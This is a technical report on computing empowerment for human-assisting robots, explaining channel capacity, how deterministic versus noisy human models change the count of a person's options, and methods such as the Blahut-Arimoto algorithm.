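# How assumed actuator noise changes computed empowerment of fine-grained action sequences

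## What is empowerment, and where does noise enter it?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how far an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed it as a general utility function for organisms and robots that have no set task. In later work, an assistant, often software that controls a robot, tries to raise a person's empowerment instead of its own. To do this, it needs a model of how precisely the person acts. The person's computed number of distinct options can fall from millions to a few when the model allows for an unsteady hand instead of assuming that every movement is exact.

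Suppose a person is steering a robot arm with a joystick to reach one of several objects on a table. An assistant reads the joystick signal and can change it before the motors respond, but it has no information about which object the person wants. Roboticists use the term shared autonomy when a person and an assistant control one machine together. *SAPS* (2026) describes the classical approach as inferring the person's intent, then arbitrating between the person's commands and the machine's own plan. The inference is fragile because, as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out, people may act poorly by the standard of their own goals, change those goals, or not know them. An assistant could instead help without guessing the goal, by moving the arm to a position from which the person can steer it to any of the objects.

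*Assistron* (2026) offers some evidence that users care about more than effort. Its user study compared direct joystick control with a system that combines the user's commands with a pretrained robot controller. Users reported much less mental and physical effort with the combined system and rated it quicker and easier to use, but they gave it lower scores for trust and for an item headed "Wanted". The ratings don't establish why, and a feeling of lost control is only one possible reason.

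### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The mathematics of empowerment comes from the theory of communication. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely objects has 3 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who already knows X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

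I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is the average amount that X reveals about Y, and it comes out the same in the other direction.

An example in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) shows why counting errors is a poor way to measure how much information gets through a noisy channel. A source sends 1,000 binary symbols a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and noise flips one symbol in a hundred. About 990 symbols a second arrive correctly, but the receiver can't tell which ones are wrong, and this uncertainty reduces the information received by 81 bits a second, to 919. If the noise grows until the received symbols are independent of the transmitted ones, about half are still correct by chance, but no information gets through, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. Similarly, if an arm can move in only two ways and moves the intended way half the time,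 the joystick gives no control over it.

Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Capacity depends only on the channel, that is, on the probabilities p(y|x) that link each input to each output. *Lecture 9* (Bouda, 2012) gives the example of a faulty 26-key typewriter on which each keystroke is equally likely to print the right letter or the next one along. Its capacity is log₂ 26 − 1 = log₂ 13, about 3.7 bits per keystroke, the same as that of a noiseless typewriter with 13 keys. A typist can reach this capacity by using only every other key, since no two of those 13 keys can print the same letter.

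### From capacity to empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied capacity to action. The sender is the agent's actuators and the receiver is its own sensors, a moment later. The channel is everything in between, the agent's body included. In the form that suits an assistant, the empowerment of an agent in state s is

E(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

where A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions and Sₙ is the state that follows it. The number n is the horizon. The 2005 definition has the agent's sensor reading in the place of Sₙ, on the view that an agent controls only what it can perceive. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, who brought the measure to human assistance, use the final state itself. Otherwise the formula has hardly moved, and *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a recent primer on such measures, gives it in the original form.

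Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) considers an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result. This agent has no control over what it perceives, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has 1 bit of empowerment. Without noise, empowerment depends only on the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

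In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) simulated a less trivial case, a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent pushes the cart left or right ten times and then reads the pole's angle, which the simulation sorts into 101 bins. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of pushes, but capacity cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of inputs or the number of outputs, whichever is smaller. Empowerment here is therefore at most log₂ 101, about 6.7 bits, rather than 10. Once the pole leans past a critical angle, empowerment drops abruptly to zero because the pole falls whatever the agent does. An agent that always moved towards higher empowerment balanced the pole without being given that task.

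Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, regardless of what it will do. Klyubin and colleagues describe the calculation as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The calculation maximises over every probability distribution p(a₁…aₙ) of action sequences, including ones no person would choose, and uses the best one only to compute the number. A person who reaches for the red cup every morning therefore has the same empowerment as one who varies. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead defines "effective empowerment" as the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, so someone who always made the same push in a given state would score zero.

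The standard definition also takes action sequences to be open-loop, so the agent chooses all n actions before the first one and carries them out without observing the results along the way. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in their survey chapter *Empowerment* that this makes the computation far easier, because each sequence can be treated as one big action with no inner structure. A person steering an arm with a joystick, by contrast, works closed-loop, watching the arm and correcting it as it moves.

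Bits are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them back into a number of choices. The effective number of options is 2 to the power of the empowerment:

N = 2ᴱ

Three bits correspond to 8 options, and the faulty typewriter's 3.7 bits correspond to 13. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) similarly interprets its own, related measure of human power as the effective number of goals a person can attain. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits.

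With noise, the effective number of options need not be whole. Suppose a person has a switch with two positions, and one flick in a hundred goes the wrong way. This is equivalent to Shannon's channel, whose capacity of 0.919 bits per use corresponds to 2^0.919 ≈ 1.89 options. Capacity is a rate that holds over many uses of a channel, when the sender can build redundancy into long messages, and the effective number is how many perfectly distinguishable choices per use would carry as much information. A person who reaches once for a cup builds in no such redundancy. For a noisy channel, the effective number is therefore best read as a common scale for comparing situations, rather than as a count of the choices available to the person.

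### Where noise enters

Between what the person means to do and what anyone sees happen, there are several links.

```
intended command  -->  executed command  -->  state  -->  observation
                   ^                            ^     ^
            actuator noise                   outcome noise
```

If errors simply add, the chain reads

uₜ = aₜ + εₜ

Sₙ = F(s, u₁, …, uₙ) + w

Oₙ = Sₙ + v

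Here aₜ is the command the person intends at step t, uₜ is the command the machine executes, and F is the response of the world. εₜ is actuator noise, such as a tremor, a slip or a thumb that pushes a little too far. It arises before the world responds, so it passes through F together with the intended command. w and v are outcome noise, which arises after the world has responded. For example, w includes a draught that shifts a light object after the arm lets go of it, and v includes errors from an unreliable sensor. Klyubin and colleagues encountered sensor errors when they measured the empowerment of a Sony robot dog, whose infrared distance sensor picked up reflections from the table.

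Shannon separates noise from distortion, in which a given signal always becomes the same received signal. If no two signals become the same one, the receiver can undo the distortion and no information is lost. The difference matters in shared autonomy, where an assistant can alter a person's commands before the robot executes them. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), the assistant, called a copilot, adds corrections to the operator's movements and amplifies the operator's rotations in screwing tasks. Amplification by a fixed factor is pure distortion and loses no information as long as the robot doesn't reach a limit. A correction that sends many different movements to the same end point does lose information, even though it isn't random.

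Noise lowers empowerment when it makes the outcomes of different commands overlap, but is harmless otherwise. Bouda gives the example of a channel with two inputs, each of which leads at random to one of two outputs, with no output in common. The channel still carries a full bit because the output always identifies the input. Similarly, if an unsteady push to the left ends somewhere on the left half of a table, and an unsteady push to the right ends somewhere on the right half, a person who cares only about the side still has two distinct options. A fine-grained set of commands is exposed to overlap in a way that a coarse set is not, because neighbouring commands are already close together.

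The formula for E(s) also doesn't specify which link in the chain counts as the action. In the diagram of Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, the channel starts at the actuator, which the agent sets freely, and there is no separate link for a command that comes out wrong. Their model can still include a tremor, because it has a variable for the rest of the system that can cover the agent's body, but the modeller has to add the tremor. If the modeller treats the joystick signal as the action, the channel starts at the executed command and leaves out the person's slips. The result is a deterministic human model, in which every command happens exactly as the person intended. Recording joystick signals doesn't solve this, since the recording doesn't distinguish a jerk of the hand from a decision.

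### Real noise and assumed noise

"The noise in the person's actions" can refer to two quantities. The real noise, σ, is how far the person's hand actually strays from what they intended. The assumed noise, σ̂, is the noise level in the assistant's model of the person. Practice lowers σ and fatigue raises it, but σ̂ stays the same unless the assistant updates its model. A programmer who edits σ̂ immediately changes the computed empowerment without changing how capable the person is.

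Salge and colleagues make the same distinction for an agent that computes its own empowerment. The true value depends on the agent's body and the world around it, while the computed value also depends on the quality of the agent's world model. When an assistant computes a person's empowerment, it uses its own model of the world, and the standard formula gives it no way to detect that the person fails to use the options it has counted.

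Heitzig and Potham also object that the standard measure ignores bounded rationality, and they build their own measure on an explicit model of how people behave. Bounded rationality can lead a person to choose a bad command, while actuator noise can make them execute a good one badly. Heitzig and Potham's measure could reflect either, because it depends on the probability that the person attains each goal. The model's parameters still have to be estimated or assumed.

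An assistant turns all this into behaviour by way of its reward, the score that its training teaches it to maximise. Du and colleagues add a term for the person's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

R = R_original + c · E_human

The first part covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient c sets the weight of the second. Neither part needs to include the person's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) pursues the same aim in programming, where the assistant completes predictable stretches of code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. In the formula, though, E_human is the assistant's estimate. The assistant tries out actions, uses its model to compute the person's empowerment in each resulting state, and learns to favour the actions that lead to higher values. If σ̂ is too low, the assistant can earn reward for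 opening up choices that the person's movements are too imprecise to select reliably.

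## How many options does a deterministic human model count?

With a deterministic human model, computing empowerment means counting the different end states that the person's commands can produce. The model removes actuator noise but not outcome noise, so the count is exact only if the assistant's simulator adds no outcome noise. A physics simulator adds none unless a programmer puts it in.

### The number of reachable end states

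Fix the starting state s and the horizon n. Without noise, each action sequence A = (a₁…aₙ) leads to exactly one end state, so the conditional entropy H(Sₙ|A) is zero:

I(A;Sₙ) = H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ|A) = H(Sₙ)

Let M(s) be the number of different end states that the sequences can reach from s. The entropy of a quantity with M possible values is at most log₂ M, and it equals log₂ M only when all the values are equally likely. The maximisation over p(a₁…aₙ) can always make them equally likely. As Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, show, it is enough to pick one sequence for each end state, give each of these sequences the probability 1/M, and never use the others. Therefore

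E(s) = log₂ M(s)

and the effective number of options, 2ᴱ, is M(s) itself.

A noise-free model counts the distinct end states a person can reach. It is often described as counting action sequences, but the two numbers agree only if no two sequences end in the same state. Suppose a person moves a cursor one square left or right, twice. There are four sequences, but left-right and right-left both finish at the starting square, which leaves three end states and an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Someone who chose among the four sequences uniformly at random would finish at the starting square half the time, so the end state would have an entropy of only 1.5 bits. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that a uniform choice among sequences doesn't generally reach all end states equally often unless every sequence ends in a different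 one.

### When sequences merge

The first published example of empowerment, a maze that Salge and colleagues reproduce in their survey chapter, shows how far the number of action sequences can exceed the number of end states. The agent stands on a cell of a 10 × 10 grid with internal walls. At each step it moves north, east, south or west, or stays where it is, and a move into a wall has no effect. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, which would give 11.6 bits of empowerment if they all ended in different cells. The actual values range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or about 11 to 46 end states, depending on the starting cell. Even from the cell with the highest empowerment, an average of about 68 sequences lead to each end state.

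Most of this merging would happen even without walls, because north then east leads to the same cell as east then north, and a step west undoes a step east. On an endless grid without walls, five steps can reach only the 61 cells that are at most five moves away, which gives 5.9 bits. The walls and the outer boundary reduce the 61 cells to between 11 and 46, depending on where the agent stands.

That last reduction makes the score useful. If no sequences merged, every cell would score 11.6 bits. Because more of them merge in a dead end than at a junction, the score is higher where the agent can get to more places. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012) write in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* that someone in a maze who doesn't yet know where the goal is would do well to wait at the spot from which they can reach the most other places. An assistant can find this spot even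 with no noise in its model of the person. Sequences also merge in the gridworld where Du and colleagues tested assistance.

If every action sequence ends in the same state, empowerment is zero, however many sequences there are. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example with three states and two actions. At a horizon of five there are 32 possible sequences, but neither action leads out of the third state, so empowerment there is still zero.

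Noiseless counts can produce fairly elaborate behaviour. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent in a world of blocks divided by a stream of lava that kills on contact. A dead agent's movement commands do nothing, so all its action sequences have the same outcome. The agent had no task and took whichever action led to the state with the highest estimated count of reachable locations. It usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger side. A block world is a favourable case for counting, though, because an agent is either in a given location or not.

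### When no two sequences end alike

If every sequence leads to its own end state, M is the number of sequences. With |A| actions available at each step, empowerment is

E = log₂ |A|ⁿ = n log₂ |A|

and it grows in proportion to the horizon, without limit.

A state can have this property because of what the modeller includes in it. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses its current position and every action it has taken. Moving left then right ends on the same square as moving right then left, but the agent's records differ, so the two sequences lead to two different end states. A programmer could create the same situation by accident, for instance by adding a log of the person's recent commands to the state that the assistant uses.

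In continuous dynamics, the order of the commands can leave a trace in the motion itself. Take an invented example, a puck that slides along a table and loses a tenth of its speed at each step. The person gives it one of five pushes, from −2 (hard left) to 2 (hard right), and its speed follows

vₜ = 0.9 vₜ₋₁ + aₜ

An early push has more time to fade than a late one, so pushing right then left no longer gives the same final speed as pushing left then right, and no two different sequences end at the same speed. Suppose two did. Let k be the last step where they differ, and d the difference between their pushes at that step. Then d, plus 0.9 times the difference one step earlier, plus 0.81 times the one before that, and so on, must be zero. Multiplying the sum by 10ᵏ⁻¹ turns every term into a whole number and every term after the first into a multiple of 9. The first term, 10ᵏ⁻¹d, must then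 be a multiple of 9 too. Since 10ᵏ⁻¹ shares no factor with 9, d must be a multiple of 9, which is impossible because d is a non-zero whole number between −4 and 4.

The puck and the endless grid both offer five actions per step, but their scores soon have little in common:

| Horizon | Action sequences | End cells on the endless grid | Grid empowerment | Puck empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.9 bits | 11.6 bits |
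| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.8 bits | 23.2 bits |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | 841 | 9.7 bits | 46.4 bits |

After ten steps from rest, the puck can have any of nearly ten million speeds, all between −13 and 13 and less than 0.000003 apart on average. The deterministic model counts each one as an option the person can select at will.

Even with continuous dynamics, different action sequences can end in the same state. A cursor that moves in fixed increments can reach the same position through different sequences, just as on a grid, and an arm pressed against a hard stop ends in the same place however hard the person pushes. But this requires an exact coincidence or a limit. When an arm or a vehicle moves smoothly, a typical sequence ends at a point slightly different from all the others.

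The score becomes infinite if commands can take any real value in a range, as with a joystick. For example, a single command might take any value between 0 and 1, with the end state reproducing it exactly. If that interval is divided into k equal segments, the end state reveals which segment the command came from, so the channel carries at least log₂ k bits. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the capacity has no upper bound. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this in which the state is read at a random stopping time, which multiplies the bits by a constant factor and leaves the result infinite. Salge and colleagues explain the infinite result by noting that a real number of unlimited precision can store any amount of information. Limiting the force of the push or shortening the horizon doesn't make the score finite, because the argument already uses a bounded interval and a single command.

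### Rounding and sampling

A simulation never returns an infinite count, because computers store real numbers with limited precision. The resulting limit is meaningless as a measure of a person's control. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits, so neighbouring numbers near a position of 1 metre are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres apart, which is less than the width of a proton. Salge and colleagues say that a deterministic simulation of this kind has no natural noise level, and that its empowerment can go as high as the logarithm of the number of action sequences. The modeller has to add something, such as a suitable amount of noise, to make the empowerment value meaningful.

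Rounding can also separate sequences that should end at the same position. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, movements of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 0.6000000000000001 in that order but to 0.6 in reverse order. A program that compares end positions exactly would count these as two options.

The obvious fix is to sort end states into bins and count each bin as one outcome. Action sequences with slightly different end states can then merge again, but the result depends on where the bin edges fall. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. A step in either direction from 1.0 ends in the same bin, while the two directions from 1.5 lead to different bins, so the agent appears to have more control at 1.5 even though the line is the same at both points. Very fine bins bring back the original problem, because each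 sampled action then tends to land in its own bin. The bin width is in effect a guess about how small a difference still matters, and if the assistant's designer picks it for computational convenience, the guess isn't based on what matters to the person.

Sampling imposes a different ceiling. In the block world of Salge and colleagues, the agent had 12 actions and looked 15 steps ahead, which makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences, far too many to try. The program instead drew 1,000 sequences at random, counted the different locations where they ended, and took the logarithm. If a random sequence ends in state s with probability p(s), the expected number of states found in m draws is approximately

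M − Σ (1 − p(s))ᵐ

The estimate approaches the true value from below, and does so slowly if the draws rarely reach some states. In a test with ten equally likely end states, well under 50 draws gave a good estimate. More uneven distributions needed more draws. The method suits the block world because there are far more sequences than end states; one of the worlds had only 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 locations.

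The same method fails for the puck. At a horizon of ten there are nearly ten million equally likely end speeds, and 1,000 random sequences will all end differently about 95 per cent of the time. The estimate is then log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, against a true value of 23.2. At a horizon of 20 the true value doubles, but the estimate stays at 10 bits. Drawing 2,000 sequences would add one bit. An estimate of about 10 bits from 1,000 trajectories is therefore suspect, because when different sequences don't lead to the same end state, a sampled count measures the size of the sample.

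### Why the score stops guiding the assistant

The count does not depend on how far apart the end states are. In discussing a method that keeps only a small selection of action sequences, Salge and colleagues mention that without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring places are as good as two that end in completely different ones. In the puck example, suppose syrup covers part of the table and every push there has a thousandth of its usual effect. The possible speeds in the syrup are a thousand times closer together, but there are just as many of them, so the score is exactly the same. An assistant that cared only about this score would have no reason to move the puck out of the syrup, even though the person can barely move it there.

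Ji and colleagues prove this point as a theorem. They consider K skills, meaning behaviours that an agent selects at the start and then carries out, whose outcomes are all distinguishable but lie inside a ball of radius ε. The information grows with log K, without limit. But for any goal whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the choice of skill can change the expected value by no more than 2ε, however many skills there are. With a radius of half a millimetre and a value of one point per metre, a person with a million such options, nominally 19.9 bits, could gain at most a thousandth of a point by choosing well. The deterministic model ranks this person far above someone who can only send the arm to one of the four corners of a table, which is 2 bits.

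The theorem assumes that nearby outcomes have similar value. This fails for threading a needle, where a fraction of a millimetre decides between success and failure. Closely spaced end points would be worth having there, if the person could really select them. Ji and colleagues have a more favourable result for discrete worlds. If rewards vary independently from state to state, the average value of being able to choose a skill after learning the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information. This fits the success of noiseless counts in mazes and block worlds, but it is a lower bound, so the state with more bits isn't guaranteed to be the better one. They warn against applying the result to continuous spaces with smooth rewards.

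The score also becomes the same almost everywhere. The puck has n log₂ 5 bits from every starting speed, whether or not it is in the syrup. An assistant whose reward includes c · E_human then receives the same bonus whatever it does, so increasing c doesn't affect its choices. With real-valued commands, the scores are infinite and can't be ranked. Only a complete loss of control, such as an arm locked in a clamp, still lowers the score, and even that may not if the arm can flex slightly inside the clamp.

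Salge and colleagues call this flatness the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who know everything and can do anything, see no structure in the world worth responding to, and have to act through figures of limited knowledge and power, such as the fighters at Troy. It can arise because an agent has too much power. In the 10 × 10 maze, a horizon of 100 steps lets the agent reach every cell from every other, so each cell scores log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. It can also arise because an agent perceives too much, like the one that remembers all its actions. Either way, capacity in every state rises to the maximum allowed by the smaller of the two sets, actions or outcomes. For empowerment to distinguish one state from another, the agent needs limits on what it can sense and do, and in 2013 Salge and colleagues called the choice of those limits an open research question. A deterministic human model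 removes one of the most natural limits, the person's imprecision, which the next section restores.

In practice the assistant still acts when the score is flat. The program in Salge and colleagues' block world breaks ties at random, and sampling makes exact ties less common. If one action leads to 1,000 different end points in 1,000 samples and another leads to 999 because two samples happened to end at the same point, the estimates differ by about 0.0014 bits. An assistant that always takes the higher estimate would choose the first action, but it might choose the second on the next set of samples.

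## How many options remain when the person's actions are noisy?

Suppose a person controls a robot arm with six commands (left, right, forward, back, open the gripper, close it) and gives ten of them in a row. There are 6¹⁰ possible sequences, about 60 million, and if each leads to a different outcome, all of them count as options under a deterministic human model. But people sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose that at each step the arm executes a command other than the intended one with probability e, that the five wrong commands are equally likely, and that slips at different steps are independent.

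### What a slip costs

Someone who knows which command the person intended is still uncertain about which one the arm executed. The uncertainty about whether a slip happened is

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If a slip did happen, which has probability e, another log₂ 5 bits of uncertainty remain about which wrong command came out. So H(U|A) = H(e) + e log₂ 5, whatever the intended command. The choice of commands affects only H(U), the overall uncertainty about the executed command, which is largest, at log₂ 6, when the person intends all six equally often. The capacity of one step is therefore

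C(e) = log₂ 6 − H(e) − e log₂ 5

and since the slips are independent, ten steps carry ten times as much.

| Slip probability | Bits per step | Bits in ten steps | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 | 25.8 | 60 million |
| 1% | 2.48 | 24.8 | 29 million |
| 5% | 2.18 | 21.8 | 3.7 million |
| 10% | 1.88 | 18.8 | 470,000 |
| 30% | 1.01 | 10.1 | 1,100 |
| 83.3% (5/6) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

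A slip rate of 1 per cent is enough to halve the effective number of options, because the losses multiply from step to step. At 5 per cent, each step gives the equivalent of about 4.5 perfectly executed commands instead of six, and at 30 per cent about two. The deterministic model therefore overcounts by a larger factor as the horizon grows. With 5 per cent slips, it overcounts by a factor of 16 after ten steps and about 265 after twenty.

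At e = 5/6, all six commands are equally likely to be executed whatever the person intends, so capacity is zero. Capacity rises again as e increases further. At e = 1, the intended command is never executed, but capacity is still 0.26 bits per step because the executed command rules out one of the six commands the person could have intended.

As before, the effective number is not the number of sequences the person can produce at will. At a slip rate of 30 per cent, all ten commands come out as intended less than 3 per cent of the time. To be reliable on a single attempt, the person has to choose among fewer, more distinct sequences, for instance by giving the same command ten times. The most frequent executed command is then the intended one about 99 times in 100, but only six choices remain.

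The number of options depends on the pattern of the slips as well as their rate. Suppose the six commands are directions arranged in a circle, and a slip always lands on one of the two neighbouring directions. The uncertainty about which wrong command came out falls from log₂ 5 bits to 1 bit. With 30 per cent slips, ten steps then carry 14.0 bits, or about 17,000 options, instead of the 1,100 for evenly spread slips. For any given slip rate, capacity is lowest when slips are spread evenly over all the wrong commands. A modeller who knows only the rate and assumes an even spread will therefore underestimate the person's empowerment if the real slips have a pattern.

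### A ceiling, whatever the world does

The calculation stops at the executed commands and ignores the arm, the table and the objects. Empowerment depends on the state S at the end, but the world can't restore information that a slip has destroyed. The proof takes two lines. The information that the intended commands A share with the executed commands U and the end state S together can be split up in two ways:

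I(A;U) + I(A;S|U) = I(A;S) + I(A;U|S)

The world responds only to what the machine executes, so for anyone who already knows U, the end state reveals nothing more about A, and I(A;S|U) is zero. This leaves

I(A;S) = I(A;U) − I(A;U|S) ≤ I(A;U)

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds for every way of choosing the commands, including the best one, so empowerment cannot exceed the capacity of the noisy channel between the person's commands and the actions carried out. If 5 per cent of the commands are slips, a better gripper or a more convenient arrangement of the objects cannot raise ten-step empowerment above 21.8 bits.

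Noisy empowerment also can't exceed the deterministic value, because the intended commands can't share more information with the end state than the executed commands do. Which of the two ceilings is lower depends on the world. The puck and the endless grid of the previous section both offer five commands a step, and with 30 per cent slips, ten steps carry at most 8.4 bits. On the grid, the lower ceiling is still the number of reachable cells, 221 or 7.8 bits. Slips limit the puck more, reducing nearly ten million options to about 340. The puck reaches this ceiling exactly, because every executed push can be recovered from its end speed. Syrup on the table would not change the 8.4-bit figure, since slips alter the pushes before the table responds to them.

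All of this applies to commands that the person fixes in advance. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) expect such open-loop values to understate an agent's control when it could respond to a disturbance during the sequence.

When sequences merge and the person also slips, empowerment can be lower than both ceilings. The cursor in the previous section moves one square left or right, twice, so its three end squares limit empowerment to 1.58 bits. If one command in ten comes out reversed, the slips alone limit it to 1.06 bits, and the two effects together reduce it to 0.80 bits, or 1.75 options. This value has no simple formula because the best way to choose the commands is no longer obvious.

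### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The standard way to find that value is an algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto published in 1972. It starts from any guess at the best distribution of action sequences and improves it round by round:

1. Give every sequence a a starting probability p(a), usually the same for all.
2. Work out how often each end state would occur overall, p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a).
3. For each sequence, compute how far its outcomes stand out from this average: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].
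4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to the second step, and stop when the average Σ p(a) d(a) hardly changes. That average is the estimate of empowerment in bits.

The multiplication raises the probability of sequences with unusual outcomes and lowers the probability of those whose outcomes other sequences already produce. Salge and colleagues point out that the starting guess must give every sequence a nonzero probability, since multiplying zero always gives zero.

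The cursor example has four sequences, each with a starting probability of 0.25. Left-left and right-right have d = 1.06 bits because they mostly end on squares that the others rarely reach. Left-right and right-left both tend to end in the middle and have d = 0.32 bits. The first estimate is the average, 0.69 bits. One update raises the probabilities of left-left and right-right to 0.31 each and the estimate to 0.77 bits. A second update gives 0.79 bits. In the limit, the person would choose left-left and right-right 40 per cent of the time each and the mixed sequences the remaining 20 per cent, which yields 0.80 bits.

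Capacity can never exceed the largest d(a) in any round, so this upper limit can be used to check how close the estimate is to the true value. A small change between rounds doesn't prove that it is close. For the cursor, the upper limits in the first three rounds are 1.06, 0.93 and 0.87 bits, so after three rounds the capacity must lie between 0.79 and 0.87 bits.

Skipping the updates and assuming that the person picks sequences uniformly can greatly underestimate empowerment. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone give the example of an agent with a hundred actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. A uniform choice yields less than a tenth of a bit, although the agent can choose between two outcomes. The algorithm corrects this in a single update. It multiplies the probability of the last action by 100 and barely changes the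 others, so after rescaling the last action has probability one half and the estimate is exactly 1 bit.

The same authors applied the method to a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, where each attempted move has a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one. The taxi has six actions: four moves, picking up a passenger and dropping one off. Three steps allow 216 sequences, but three-step empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits, or roughly 5 to 16 options. Some of that reduction comes from different sequences leading to the same state, and some from the random moves. The differences between locations remained informative despite the noise. Empowerment rose where a passenger was waiting, and at the destination once the passenger was in the car, because an extra action had an effect there.

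### When outcomes form a continuum

The sum over end states in the third step becomes an integral if the end state is a position or a speed. For most systems nobody can solve this integral exactly, so Jung, Polani and Stone replace it with an average over random samples (Monte Carlo integration). They first run the simulator to find where each action sequence ends. The simulator is deterministic, so they put a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of possible outcomes around each end point. In this report's terms this is outcome noise, though they say it can represent limited precision in either the actions or the sensors.

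The program then draws samples from every cloud, 200 per sequence in the experiments. For each sample, it divides the probability of that end state under the sequence that produced it by the average probability under all the sequences, weighted by p(a). The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the samples, replaces d(a). The remaining steps are unchanged.

If a sequence's cloud lies far from all the others, its samples could hardly have come from anywhere else, the ratio is large, and the sequence counts as a separate option. If two clouds coincide, their samples could equally well have come from either, and having both sequences adds nothing. Salge and colleagues describe the noise as a kind of "distance measure" between actions. This is what the deterministic count lacked. For two sequences in one dimension, the capacity depends only on the distance between their end points relative to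 the standard deviation s of the noise:

| Distance between end points | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.002 bits |
| 1 s | 0.16 bits |
| 2 s | 0.49 bits |
| 4 s | 0.91 bits |
| 6 s | 0.99 bits |

A deterministic model gives 1 bit of empowerment in every row. With noise, two end points give almost 1 bit when they are six standard deviations apart and almost 0 bits when they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

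In the experiments, an agent that always moved towards higher empowerment swung a pendulum up and balanced it, kept a bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions, and brought a two-link robot gymnast into a handstand. The pendulum's noise had a variance of 0.01 in both angle and angular velocity, or a standard deviation of about 6 degrees for the angle. The bicycle's noise variance was one-tenth as large. Both variances are part of the agent's model and were not measured on a real motor or rider.

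Sampling adds its own error. Starting upright, the bicycle agent recovered when the bicycle was tipping to one side at 20 degrees a second, but fell when it was tipping to the other side at the same rate. The two cases are symmetric, so the results should have been the same. When Jung, Polani and Stone repeated the experiment with more samples, the agent recovered in both cases.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The program has to compare every sample with every sequence, so the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. The pendulum had only 5³ = 125 sequences, which required about 3 million comparisons for each state. The puck's ten-step sequences would require about 2 × 10¹⁶. Jung, Polani and Stone limited the number of sequences for the bicycle and the gymnast by holding each action for four simulation steps, which covers the same time with fewer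 decisions.

### Range divided by noise

When the person can reach any point in an interval, there is an estimate that needs no algorithm. Let X be the intended outcome, anywhere in an interval of length L, and let the actual outcome be S = X + W, where W is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. For continuous quantities information theory uses differential entropy, written h, which can be negative but whose differences still measure information. The information that S carries about X is h(S) − h(W), and for Gaussian noise

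h(W) = ½ log₂(2πe s²)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms, 2.718, and not a slip probability. Without noise h(W) is minus infinity, which is where the infinite capacities of the previous section come from.

Suppose that the person aims uniformly over the interval, so that h(X) = log₂ L. A standard theorem, the entropy power inequality, gives a lower limit on the entropy of a sum of independent quantities:

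2^(2h(S)) ≥ 2^(2h(X)) + 2^(2h(W)) = L² + 2πe s²

Taking half the logarithm and subtracting h(W) gives

E ≥ ½ log₂(1 + L² / (2πe s²))

The upper limit follows because a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance. Outcomes inside an interval of length L have a variance of at most L²/4, so E can't exceed ½ log₂(1 + L²/(4s²)). The upper and lower limits are never much more than one bit apart, and the true capacity approaches the lower one when the noise is small compared with the range.

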